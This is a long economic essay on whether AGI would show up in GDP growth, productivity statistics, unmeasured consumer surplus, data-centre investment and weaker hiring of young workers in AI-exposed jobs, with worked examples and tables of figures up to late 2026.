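The method Fiszbein and colleagues used for hydropower would also work for AI. Researchers could choose work that AI is supposed to be good at and compare output per hour between lightly regulated firms with modern records and firms with strict rules and paper files. If output per hour rose quickly only in the first group, that would point to a lag. If it stayed flat in both, it would be hard to blame strict rules and paper files.

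The release of a better model can also help show what limits a firm's use of AI. If staff suddenly hand over work they used to keep for themselves, and the firm has changed nothing else, the old model's ability must have been the obstacle. If a much better model makes no difference, the obstacle is probably in the firm.

Epoch AI tried to automate its own staff's work and failed, even though conditions favoured adoption. Its researchers understand the models, have access to the best ones and want to use them, so regulation and ignorance can't explain the failure. The example is small, but it suggests that missing ability is at least a large part of why the systems of late 2026 haven't replaced more work, though slow organisations may also contribute.

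### How long is too long?

Each year that growth stays flat, it becomes less plausible that AGI exists but its effect on growth is delayed, and the plausibility falls faster if the expected delay was short. Suppose AGI exists and its effect on growth has a fixed chance of becoming visible each year. The table gives the probability that no effect would be visible yet.

| Chance of a visible effect each year | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
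|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 30% | 17% | 3% | Under 0.1% |

Someone who thinks AI is like electricity might choose the first row, and shouldn't be surprised by ten years of flat growth. Patel would presumably choose the last row or something higher, so for him five flat years would be strong evidence that AGI doesn't exist. Suppose both start out thinking AGI is as likely to exist as not, and are sure growth would be flat without it. After five such years, the first person would still give AGI a 44% chance of existing, while Patel would give it only 14%.

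Which row applies depends on the kind of system. A model that each firm has to train, connect and supervise is a lot like an electric motor, so a lag of 20 years or more would be unsurprising. The historical lags are a poor guide for a true drop-in remote worker, because it could itself do most of the work that caused them, such as learning the new equipment and redesigning procedures around it. Five years of ordinary productivity growth in lightly regulated office industries would then be very hard to explain as a lag. GDP as a whole could stay flat for longer, since weak links elsewhere might hold it back.

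The five years would have to start when the system went on sale at a price firms would pay, not when ChatGPT appeared. Otherwise, a decade of slow growth could count against a system that was only a few months old.

People who attribute flat growth to a lag should say in advance how long they expect the lag to last, because a lag of unspecified length could explain any amount of flat growth. Counted from ChatGPT's release in late 2022, Messer's five to eight years will run out by the end of 2030, and Nadella's 20 to 25 years will run out in 2047.

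## What could AI do that GDP would not record?

Even if AGI spread through the economy within a few years, the growth test would work only if the extra output appeared in the official figures, and some of it might not. People may get AI services free, or for much less than the services are worth to them. They may use AI to do things they used to pay others for. AI may also make a product much cheaper without the statisticians' price index recording the fall.

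### Free and cheap services

GDP values things at what buyers pay for them. If a chatbot is worth $50 a month to someone who gets it for $20, GDP includes only the $20. The other $30 is consumer surplus, the difference between what something is worth to its buyer and its price. If the chatbot is free, the whole $50 is consumer surplus.

Most people who use AI pay nothing. *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) compares 15.5 million subscribers to ChatGPT's standard paid plan with about 400 million weekly users, so roughly 96% of users weren't on that plan.

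Consumer surplus existed before AI, though. Tap water and television have always been worth far more to people than they cost, and GDP has never included the difference. For the growth test, the annual growth of the surplus matters, not its size.

### Work that people stop buying

Suppose a family pays an accountant $300 to do its tax return. The next year it does the return itself with a free chatbot and spends the $300 on restaurant meals. If the accountant finds a job in the restaurant, GDP stays the same. The family now has both the tax return and the meals, but GDP counts only the meals, because it leaves out most of what people do for themselves at home. If the accountant doesn't find other work, GDP falls. Coyle and Poquiz expect recorded output to fall in a similar way when chatbots give people medical or legal help, even though the results are as good or better.

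Some evidence points to gains at home. Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, studied browsing records from the home computers of more than 200,000 American households between 2021 and 2024. To separate the effect of ChatGPT from other changes in people's lives, they relied on differences in how much time households already spent on the kinds of website it could replace. Households that took up ChatGPT spent much more time on online leisure but no less on productive tasks, such as studying or looking for a job.

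Blank and colleagues infer that ChatGPT made people 76% to 176% more efficient at the productive tasks. They couldn't see how much the households got done, so these figures depend on their model of how people divide their time. The data also leave out phone use.

Some gains at work may also go unrecorded in GDP. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed Korean workers and estimate that generative AI reduces the time their work takes by 3.8%, but that they mostly spend the saved time on leisure while on the job. If someone finishes 40 hours of work in 38.5 and reads the news for the other 1.5, the employer still reports 40 hours and the same output, so measured productivity doesn't change.

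### The price of a translated page

Statisticians calculate real output by dividing spending by a price index, so an error in the index becomes an error in growth. Suppose clients spend $100 on ten pages of translation. AI then cuts the price of a page from $10 to $1, and the clients order twice as many pages, so their spending falls to $20.

If the price index records the fall, it drops from 100 to 10. Real output is then $20 ÷ 0.10, or $200 at the old prices, double what it was. But statisticians might treat AI translation as a separate product. They would start tracking its price at $1, so the index would not include the drop from $10. Real output would appear to fall by 80%, to $20.

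Real output also depends on quality. If clients think two AI-translated pages are worth one page by a human translator, the 20 new pages are worth the same as the ten old ones, and real output hasn't changed.

| How statisticians treat AI translation | Price index | Real output at old prices | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same product, equally good | 10 | $200 | +100% |
| Same product, half as good | 20 | $100 | None |
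| Separate product | 100 | $20 | −80% |

To choose the right row, statisticians have to know how good the AI's work is, and that can change with every new model. Coyle and Poquiz point out that the usual methods of adjusting for quality suit products with stable, visible features, such as cars.

Statisticians have made this kind of mistake before. Mobile phones entered the American consumer price index about ten years after they went on sale, when their prices had fallen by roughly 80% (Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf, *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, 2016). In the 1990s the Boskin Commission, which reviewed the index, estimated that missed quality improvements in new goods were worth at least 0.5% a year.

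Whether GDP is wrong also depends on who the clients are. If a publisher buys the translation, the translation is an intermediate input. Statisticians who underestimate the translators' output will also underestimate the publisher's inputs, and the two errors cancel out in GDP, as Byrne and colleagues also point out for computer chips. GDP will then be right as long as the price index for books is right.

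This makes AI that replaces office staff easier to see in GDP than AI that creates new products. If an airline needs fewer people to handle bookings and competition forces it to cut fares, the cut will show up in the fares that statisticians already collect.

### What would people accept to give up AI?

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Avinash Collis have developed GDP-B (the B stands for benefits), a measure that adds the value of new and free goods to ordinary GDP growth. Before a product exists, GDP-B assigns it a price so high that nobody would buy it. When the product arrives, GDP-B counts a drop from that price to the actual one, even if the product is free.

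Researchers estimate what free products are worth by asking people how much money they would accept to give them up. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2023), in *GDP-B*, estimated this way that Facebook added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to growth in people's welfare, and that improvements in smartphones added about 0.63 points.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues applied the method to AI in *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026). In March 2026 they asked 1,908 American users, recruited through the survey website Prolific, whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for money. Each person saw one offer, chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The researchers fitted a curve to the answers to estimate how many people would refuse each amount.

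The average user would want $124.50 a month. With about 115 million users, that gives:

*115.3 million × $124.50 × 12 ≈ $172 billion a year*

The median was only about $11, so a minority of users accounts for most of the total. Some 12% of respondents refused even $500, and the calculation caps their valuations at that amount, which makes the total too low. But the total may be too high for other reasons. The question was hypothetical, and people may say they would refuse money that they would actually take. Almost half the respondents also used AI for work. A programmer might refuse $500 because AI helps her earn her salary, and GDP already includes what her employer sells.

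According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, the total had reached $183 billion by July 2026, up from $116 billion a year earlier. The average user's valuation fell slightly between March and July, so the latest increase came from having more users.

These sums are large compared with what the companies charged, but small compared with the whole economy. In 2024 the four largest suppliers took in about $7 billion from generative AI in the United States, against an estimated surplus of $97 billion, according to a newspaper article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025). *Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025) puts the $97 billion at 0.33% of American GDP, which was about $29.3 trillion. On the same basis, the increase of $67 billion in the year to July 2026 would have added about 0.2 percentage points to growth.

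### The missing trillions after 2004

Economists had a similar argument about the internet. After 2004, growth in American labour productivity fell from 2.8% a year to 1.3%, even as smartphones and social networks spread. Some economists suspected that much of the slowdown was an illusion, because the statistics missed the benefits people got from their phones.

Chad Syverson, who later co-wrote the paper on the productivity J-curve, worked out how much the statistics would have had to miss. If productivity growth hadn't slowed, American GDP in 2015 would have been at least $2.7 trillion higher, as Syverson (2016), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, calculated. For the slowdown to be an illusion, the average American would have had to be getting $8,400 a year of new benefits that nobody had counted. (The version he published in 2017 raised this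 to $9,300, according to CFA Institute (2017).)

Syverson found four problems with this idea:

- Productivity also slowed in 28 of the 29 other countries he examined, and the slowdown was no larger where more households had broadband or where digital industries were bigger.
- The highest estimate of the internet's added consumer surplus came to $842 billion, less than a third of the missing output. Even that valued every hour of leisure at the average wage after tax.
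- Digital industries made up only 7.7% of GDP in 2004. To account for the missing output, they would have had to produce 4.8 times as much in 2015 as in 2004, while the official figures showed 1.6 times.
- If firms had been paying workers to make products they gave away, national income should have risen above measured output. It did, but the gap opened in 1998, before the slowdown, and the extra income went to profits, not wages.

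Byrne and colleagues agree that the statistics miss a lot but found no sign that the errors had grown. The United States made more of its own computer hardware before 2004, so correcting hardware prices raises growth more in the earlier period and makes the slowdown slightly worse. Productivity also slowed in shops and factories, whose output is relatively easy to measure.

They also think free services mostly fall outside what GDP is meant to measure. Searching the web is closer to playing football with one's children than to buying something, because it mainly takes the user's time. Better search engines may improve people's lives without making businesses more productive.

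### Is AI different?

Syverson's third point, that digital industries were too small to account for trillions of dollars in unmeasured output, is weaker for AI. Jones and Tonetti put cognitive work at about a third of GDP, so if AI transformed all of that work, errors in measuring it could matter much more.

Coyle and Poquiz expect official statistics to show AI's transformation of the economy only after long delays, partly because statisticians have to update their categories first. They are also concerned about hospitals, because statisticians often estimate the output of hospitals and government offices from their costs. A hospital that used AI to make better diagnoses with fewer staff could therefore appear to produce less.

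In *Review of “Making AI Count”*, Corrado (2025) accepts that the categories are out of date but argues that total factor productivity will capture AI's cost savings, as it did for earlier technologies. She cites an estimate that making and using software accounted for about half of the growth in American labour productivity from 2017 to 2024. The estimate covers all software, so it is weak evidence about AI in particular, but it shows that growth accounting can pick up this kind of technology.

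Corrado has the better argument for a drop-in remote worker, which would do existing jobs for less money, mostly in firms that sell familiar products. Coyle and Poquiz's worries apply more to a future in which people get medical advice, lessons and entertainment directly from AI.

### Could 10% growth stay hidden?

If the economy grew 10% a year and measured growth was 2%, eight percentage points of growth would go unrecorded each year. Existing estimates of unrecorded growth are far smaller, though the comparison is rough because some of them measure welfare instead of output.

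| Source of missing growth | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Facebook | 0.05 to 0.11 |
| Generative AI, year to July 2026 | About 0.2 |
| New goods, as estimated in the 1990s | At least 0.5 |
| Better smartphones | About 0.63 |
| Needed to hide 10% growth | 8 |

The 2% baseline already includes errors of this kind, so only an increase in them would hide an acceleration.

If the statistics missed eight percentage points of growth a year, then by Syverson's method an American economy that started at $29.3 trillion would, after five years, be producing nearly $15 trillion a year more than they showed. That is about $44,000 for every person in the country, a difference large enough that people would presumably notice it.

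Time saved at home couldn't easily account for the gap. If AI saved each of America's 206 million working-age adults an hour a day, and an hour was worth $30, the time saved would be worth about $2.3 trillion a year, or nearly 8% of GDP. This would hide one year of 10% growth. To hide a second year, AI would have to save each adult another hour a day.

Errors in price indexes could hide more. If AI transformed products that made up a third of final spending, hiding about 8 percentage points of annual GDP growth would require the real output of those products to grow about 24 points a year faster than the official figures showed. That is conceivable with a very capable AI, but statisticians would have to miss nearly all of the improvement, even in products such as air travel, whose prices they already collect. The products would also have to keep their share of total spending. In the translation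 example, spending falls by 80%, so a similar error the following year would have only about a fifth of the effect.

A plausible guess is that mismeasurement could hide one percentage point of growth a year, or perhaps two if most of AI's benefits came as new services used at home. Uncounted investment in reorganising firms might hide another point for a few years. Growth of 4% or 5%, which Moll and Imas consider a reasonable baseline, could therefore look much more ordinary in the statistics. Growth of 10% would still show up as about 7% or 8%, well above anything the United States has sustained in peacetime since the Second World War.

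## What do the growth and productivity figures show up to late 2026?

No large economy is growing at 10% a year, and the world economy is growing at about 3%. By the strict growth test, AGI doesn't exist. It's harder to judge the more modest claim that AI has started to speed up growth. American productivity has grown faster since 2019 than in the decade before, but economists disagree about the cause, and the figures are too noisy to reveal a small effect.

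### How far growth is from 10%

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects the world economy to grow by 3.1% in 2026, down from 3.5% in 2025, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). It expects advanced economies to grow by 2.1%. The table compares these and other recent figures with two of Nadella's thresholds and the American averages for 1995–2004, when computers were raising productivity.

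| Measure | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Nadella's benchmark for the world | 10% |
| Nadella's figure for developed countries | 5% |
| World GDP, 2025 | 3.5% |
| US GDP, average 1995–2004 | About 3.4% |
| World GDP, 2026 (forecast) | 3.1% |
| US labour productivity, average 1995–2004 | 2.8% |
| US GDP, 2026 (forecast) | 2.3% |
| US labour productivity, 2025 | 2.3% |
| Advanced economies' GDP, 2026 (forecast) | 2.1% |
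| US labour productivity, year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |
| UK GDP, 2027 (forecast) | 1.2% |
| Euro area GDP, 2026 (forecast) | 1.1% |
| US total factor productivity, 2025 | 0.8% |

Among the major economies, India comes closest to 10% growth. The IMF expects it to grow by 7.4% in 2026, according to SteelOrbis' *IMF forecasts global economic growth to slow to 3.1 percent in 2026* (2026). That would exceed the 7% Nadella mentioned at one point in his interview, but India was growing at similar rates years before ChatGPT.

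The war in the Middle East has pushed up oil prices, which makes the world growth figure harder to interpret. *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports an IMF official's estimate that growth would have fallen to 2.5% if countries and companies hadn't drawn down their reserves and cut their oil use. A shock of that size could easily hide an AI effect of half a percentage point, but not one of seven points.

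The IMF doesn't yet claim to see an AI effect on productivity. Business Standard's *Global economy nears limits of resilience as energy squeeze persists* (2026) quotes it as saying that whether the surge in demand for AI will eventually speed up productivity growth "remains to be seen". The IMF has also modelled a scenario in which AI investment brings earlier and larger returns than it expects. World GDP in 2029 would be 0.6% higher than in its main forecast, according to the Chinese broadcaster 央广网's *IMF小幅上调全球增长预期 AI投资支撑经济韧性* (2026). That would add about 0.2 percentage points a year to growth over three years, leaving the world still far short of Nadella's test.

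### American productivity since 2019

Output per hour in American business outside farming rose by about 5% in 2020, when the pandemic closed restaurants and shops. The average rose because workers with low hourly output lost their jobs, not because technology improved. Suppose 80 of 100 workers serve food and produce $50 an hour each, while the other 20 write software and produce $200. The average is $80. If 20 of the food workers lose their jobs, the average rises to $87.50, or by about 9%, although no one produces more per hour than before. The effect reversed when people went back to work, and measured productivity fell by about 1.5% in 2022.

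More recent growth has been steadier from year to year, but the quarterly figures (again at annual rates) still fluctuate. For most quarters, the table uses the September edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Figures for the last two quarters come from the Bureau's November release, as reported in The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The totals for 2024 and 2025 are the November revisions given in Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami*.

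| | First quarter | Second | Third | Fourth | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.2% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 1.4% | 3.2% |
| 2025 | −0.9% | 4.2% | 5.2% | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| 2026 | 0.8% | 2.1% | 3.6% | – | – |

US productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. As a result, output per hour is almost 5% higher than it would have been at the slower rate. But the average since 1947 is 2.1% a year, so the recent rate is normal and the rate between 2007 and 2019 was unusually low.

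The next revision will probably raise productivity growth for the latest quarter. Three weeks after the November productivity release, the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised the estimate of GDP growth for that quarter from 3.4% to 4.3%. Businesses outside farming produce about 76% of GDP. If all the extra output came from them, their output growth would rise by about 1.2 percentage points (0.9 ÷ 0.76), and their productivity growth for the quarter would be about 4.8%. Productivity growth over the whole year would rise only from 2.1% to about 2.4%.

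The revision raised GDP growth before adjusting for inflation by only 0.6 points, so the other 0.3 came from lower estimated inflation. *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026), produced by the Rio Times' automated newsroom, traces much of the change in investment to revised software prices. AI is changing prices and quality fastest in software, so more revisions of this kind seem likely.

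### Is AI behind the faster growth?

Erik Brynjolfsson made the case for an AI effect in the Financial Times in February 2026. Revised data had just lowered the number of jobs American employers were estimated to have added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while one running estimate put GDP growth at 3.7% in the fourth quarter. He calculated that productivity had therefore grown by about 2.7% in 2025, almost double the 1.4% average of the previous decade. He thought firms were starting to see the later gains of the productivity J-curve.

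Some of this evidence has since weakened. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first put productivity growth in the fourth quarter of 2025 at 2.8%, then cut it to 1.8%, as Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4* reported, and later to 1.6%. Its current figure for all of 2025 is 2.3%, about 0.4 points below Brynjolfsson's estimate. That is still well above 1.4%, and the difference needs explaining.

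One common explanation for the productivity growth is weak hiring. In 2025, output grew by 2.5% and hours worked by 0.4%. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, output grew by 2.3% and hours by only 0.2%. These rates of output growth are ordinary for the United States, but achieving them with so little extra labour is unusual. Tariff uncertainty and reduced immigration both give employers reasons to hire fewer people. ColoradoBiz reports that economists saw AI investment raising output while hiring slowed, which is different from saying that AI did the work of the people firms didn't hire.

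Sceptics who point to weak hiring still need to explain what kept output up, because fewer workers would normally produce less. Firms may have asked existing staff to work harder, which can't continue for long, or used their machines for more of the day. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a version of total factor productivity that tries to adjust for how intensively firms use workers and equipment. Even without that adjustment, official total factor productivity growth was 0.8% in 2025, close to the average since the late 1980s. More than half of that year's growth in output per hour came from more capital per hour and a more skilled, experienced workforce.

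The timing also fits the AI explanation poorly. Haver Analytics' *Revised Productivity* dates the run of strong productivity growth from late 2022, when ChatGPT had only just come out and hardly any company was using it. After the third quarter of 2025, The Productivity Institute's *U.S. Productivity and Costs* still described AI adoption as limited, though rising. Output per hour rose 3.3% in the year to the first quarter of 2024 but only 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, although the models had become far better and more firms were using them. Brynjolfsson's side could answer that growth would have slowed even more without AI, particularly with oil so expensive, but these figures can't show whether that is true.

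Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming took a more direct approach in a 2025 article for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. They used surveys in which American workers said how much time generative AI saved them, which came to about 1.6% of all working hours. They calculated that this could have raised productivity by about 1.3% since ChatGPT's release, or a little under half a percentage point a year. That would account for most of the 0.7-point gap between growth since 2019 and growth in the period before. But the estimate assumes that people use the time they save to do more work, and the Korean workers whom Suh and Oh surveyed mostly spent theirs on leisure.

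Comparisons between industries haven't resolved the dispute either. Bick and his co-authors found that productivity growth had sped up more in industries whose workers reported larger time savings. Economists at Goldman Sachs wrote in March 2026 that they had found no meaningful relationship between AI adoption and productivity across the economy, though companies reported gains of around 30% in particular uses, such as customer support. Even a clear relationship would be hard to interpret, because industries that adopted AI early, such as software, tend to be ones where productivity was already growing quickly.

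A reasonable reading of the figures is that AI has added between zero and half a percentage point a year to American productivity growth. Both sides of the debate can accept an estimate in that range, and neither has found anything that looks like the arrival of millions of artificial workers.

### How data centres raise GDP before anyone uses them

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, drew attention to the effect of building AI in September 2025. He pointed out that investment in information-processing equipment and software was only 4% of American GDP but accounted for 92% of its growth in the first half of that year. GDP had grown at an annual rate of about 1.6%, so the contribution was:

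*0.92 × 1.6 ≈ 1.5 percentage points*

That left only 0.1 points for everything else. It was tempting to conclude that the economy would have stopped growing without AI.

Furman's 1.5 points count imported servers at their full price, but the deduction for those imports is in the 0.1 points attributed to everything else, which makes the rest of the economy look weaker than it was.

The figures from Carpinelli and colleagues allow a rough correction. Their estimate of the contribution from technology investment in the first quarter of 2025 fell by about 70% once they had subtracted technology imports. If the same was true of Furman's 1.5 points, about 1.05 points of it went on imports:

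*technology, after imports: 1.5 − 1.05 = 0.45 points*

*everything else: 0.1 + 1.05 = 1.15 points*

On these numbers, technology investment accounted for a little over a quarter of American growth, not 92%. The correction is approximate because the two estimates define technology differently, and because companies rushed to import equipment in early 2025 before new tariffs took effect. Furman's category also includes ordinary office computers and accounting software.

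Furman noted that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and guessed that extra growth elsewhere could have replaced about half of what AI investment added. He didn't himself claim that growth would have been zero. In early 2026, Jan Hatzius, the chief economist at Goldman Sachs, said AI investment had added "basically zero" to American growth in 2025, since so much of the money went to chip makers in Taiwan and South Korea.

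Messer writes that underlying growth would look even flatter without the hundreds of billions of dollars that large technology companies spent on data centres, chips and power in 2025. He is probably right that this spending raised growth, but the amount spent is a poor measure of how much. Imports were still rising in 2026. In the third quarter, spending by American consumers and on private fixed investment grew at a rate of 5.8%. GDP grew more slowly, at 4.3%, partly because some of that spending went on foreign goods.

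Imports don't reduce the building boom's effect on world growth, because one country's imports are another's exports. A server made in Taiwan for an American data centre adds its full value to world GDP, but the growth appears in Taiwan's figures instead of the United States'. According to Business Standard, Taiwan and South Korea supplied almost two thirds of the extra trade in computing hardware. So Nadella's version of the test, which uses world growth, counts more of the building boom than a test based on American growth would.

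### Could a building boom pass the growth test?

A large enough boom in data-centre spending could pass a weak version of the test even if nobody ever switched the computers on. For example, a country with a GDP of $30 trillion that would otherwise grow by 2% a year might be spending $300 billion a year on data centres. It might then raise that spending by $900 billion in each of the next two years, keep it level in the third and cut it by $900 billion in the fourth.

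| Year | Spending on data centres | GDP growth if everything is made at home | GDP growth if two thirds is imported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.2 trillion | 5% | 3% |
| 2 | $2.1 trillion | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | $2.1 trillion | 2% | 2% |
| 4 | $1.2 trillion | −1% | 1% |

(The figures are rounded, and they ignore any effect of the spending on interest rates or on other businesses.)

In the home-made case, the country reaches Nadella's 5% growth for developed countries two years running. Growth falls back in the third year, even though spending is still $2.1 trillion, because only an increase in spending adds to growth. A boom can therefore produce a false positive only while spending keeps rising, and it reduces growth when it ends.

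A false positive at 10% is much less likely. To raise growth in a $100 trillion world economy from 3% to 10%, investment would have to rise by about $7 trillion in one year and by even more the next. Messer puts the largest technology companies' total spending in 2025 at a little over $300 billion. Investors would run out of money and builders would run out of electricians long before investment spending raised growth to Nadella's benchmark.

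People who use a lower threshold, such as American growth of 4% or 5%, need to consider whether firms are getting more out of AI or just buying more of it, because the headline figure doesn't distinguish between the two. For example, growth of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026 was the fastest since the third quarter of 2023, and investment was one of the main contributors, according to Milliyet's *ABD ekonomisi üçüncü çeyrekte yüzde 4,3 büyüdü* (2026).

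An investment boom distorts labour productivity less than it distorts output, because building things adds to hours worked as well as to output. In the second quarter of 2026, American makers of durable goods, which include computers and electrical equipment, increased their output at a rate of 8.9%. Their hours rose at 5.1%, so their productivity rose at only 3.6%. But a boom can still raise average productivity by shifting work towards chip design and software, where output per hour is high, just as the restaurant closures raised it by changing the mix of work.

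### How many years of data would it take?

A small AI effect won't be visible in these figures until two kinds of error shrink. The first is error in early estimates, which statisticians base on incomplete surveys and revise as tax records and fuller surveys arrive. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) has already published four different figures for American growth in the first quarter of 2026. It began with 2.0% and cut it to 1.6%, according to Quartz (2026). The figure was 2.1% by August and is now 2.5%. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) put growth in the following quarter at 1.5%, and a month later the estimate was 2.2%.

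Even full-year productivity growth figures can be revised substantially. In January 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that productivity had grown by 1.9% in the year to the third quarter of 2025. By September 2026 it had revised that figure to 2.5%. The revision of 0.6 percentage points is nearly as large as the difference between productivity growth since 2019 and growth in the previous period.

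The other kind of error is ordinary volatility, which would remain even if every estimate were final. The eleven quarterly productivity rates since the start of 2024 average 2.3%, with a standard deviation (a measure of their typical distance from the average) of about 1.9 points. If the quarters were independent of one another, the usual 95% margin of error for their average would be:

*2 × 1.9 ÷ √11 ≈ 1.1 percentage points*

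The underlying rate could therefore be anywhere from about 1.2% to 3.4%. That range includes both the 1.5% of the slump before the pandemic and the 2.8% of the computer boom, so almost three years of data aren't enough to determine which period the current one resembles.

The same method gives a rough idea of how long economists would have to wait. Suppose they want a four in five chance of noticing a lasting rise in productivity growth, with only a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number of quarters they need is:

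*(2.8 × 1.9 ÷ the rise in percentage points)²*

| Lasting rise in growth | Data needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 28 years |
| 1 point | 7 years |
| 1.5 points, about as large as in the late 1990s | 3 years |
| 3 points | Under a year |
| 8 points, enough to go from 2% to 10% | One quarter |

These waiting times could be wrong in either direction. A good quarter often follows a bad one, as in 2025, which makes averages more reliable than the calculation assumes. But recessions and booms can affect productivity for years, which makes averages less reliable. Nobody would trust a single quarter of 10% growth either, since the American economy grew at an annual rate of more than 30% in the third quarter of 2020, when businesses reopened. Convincing evidence would require a year or two of 10% growth that wasn't a recovery from a slump.

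The 1990s fit the table fairly well. Productivity growth picked up after 1995, and Oliner and Sichel published their account of the role of computers in 2000. If AI began to have an effect of the same size in 2025, economists might be able to confirm the faster growth by about 2028, but would probably need longer to agree on the cause.

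## Would jobs, wages or interest rates show substitution sooner?

An AI system that could replace office workers should affect their jobs and pay directly, perhaps years before it changed GDP much. Long-term interest rates might move even earlier, because they depend partly on how much wealth people expect to have. Researchers have found weaker hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI, though they disagree about the cause. They haven't found large-scale replacement of workers.

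### What replacement would do to jobs and pay

If a machine can do all of somebody's work, employers have little reason to pay that person more than the machine costs. An accountant earning $60,000 a year who had to compete with the imaginary AI accountant that sells for $2,100 a year would have to accept a very low wage or change occupations. If the same system needed $80,000 of chips and electricity a year, it wouldn't threaten the accountant's job, even though it could do the same work.

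If AI could do every job that cheaply, displaced workers would have no other occupation to move to, and pay throughout the economy would fall towards the cost of the machines. Labour's share of income, the part that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital, would become very small. Employment might fall less than pay, since people who need an income may accept low wages.

Partial automation can push employment, wages and labour's share of income in either direction. The effect on employment depends on demand. Suppose AI halves the time a translator needs for a page, and the price halves too. Translators' total hours then rise by 50% if clients buy three times as many pages, but fall by 25% if clients buy only one and a half times as many.

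AI's effect on wages depends on which tasks it takes over. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites David Autor and Neil Thompson's argument that automating the easy part of a job can raise pay, because fewer people can do what remains. Automating the expert part can lower it. For instance, satellite navigation made knowing the streets less valuable to taxi drivers.

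Suppose a firm spends $60 on staff and $40 on machines for each batch of goods, so labour's share of its costs is 60%. If AI takes over a third of the staff's work for $2, the firm spends $40 on staff and $42 on everything else, and labour's share falls to 49%. If AI instead halves the cost of the machines, labour's share rises to 75%.

Labour's share can also fall without pay falling, as in the extreme scenario by Korinek and colleagues, where the economy grows enough to offset the smaller share. A small fall in the share would be hard to attribute to AI, though, because it has drifted down in the United States since about 2000, long before language models.

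### The gap among young workers

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. They followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks were to language models, then compared employment before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

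Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three:

*0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81*

Employment of young people in exposed jobs was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with that of their peers. The gap was 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. In the two most exposed groups, employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10%.

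The gap came from weaker hiring, not from more people leaving or losing their jobs. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to Anthropic's Claude instead of using it as an assistant. Base pay changed little, although the data omit bonuses and shares. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may be better at replacing what people learn from textbooks than what they learn from experience.

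They don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. In a version of their data going back to 2018, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of people in each occupation who have degrees halves the drop to 9 points. The adjustment may remove the effect of a separate cause, such as the pandemic's damage to education, but it may also remove part of AI's own effect if AI replaces the knowledge that colleges teach.

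The pandemic also makes the trend harder to read. Exposed occupations did unusually well in 2020, so part of their later decline was a return to normal. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that this accounts for 13 of the 30 points lost since the peak. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13.2 points in the payroll data, which overrepresents large firms, but only 2.2 points in a national survey, too small to distinguish from zero.

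Even if AI caused the whole gap, it replaced at most about 1.2% of the jobs in the sample. The two most exposed groups held about 57% of the age group's jobs in 2022 and are now missing about 21% of that number. The age group makes up less than 10% of the sample (0.57 × 0.21 × 0.10 ≈ 1.2%). By comparison, OpenAI's Charter definition requires AI to outperform people at most economically valuable work.

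### Could remote work be the cause?

Many of the jobs most exposed to AI are also easy to do from home. The Irish Times' *What if remote working, not AI, is to blame for weak junior* (2026) explains why remote work could hurt beginners in particular. They need more supervision than experienced staff, and they learn by watching colleagues, which is harder to do from home.

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, tested this explanation with 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. The link between AI exposure and weak junior hiring became much weaker once they accounted for remote work. The timing also helps their case, because the junior share of hires in their data was already about five percentage points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT came out (*Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*).

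But timing is also a problem for the remote-work explanation, since the gap in the payroll data was still widening in 2026, six years after offices emptied. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that adjusting for remote work reduced their estimate only from 18 points to 15. They also found a gap in jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. When they copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted fewer young hires. The two teams' data differ, however, because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles, which record a job's seniority, while the payroll records give workers' ages.

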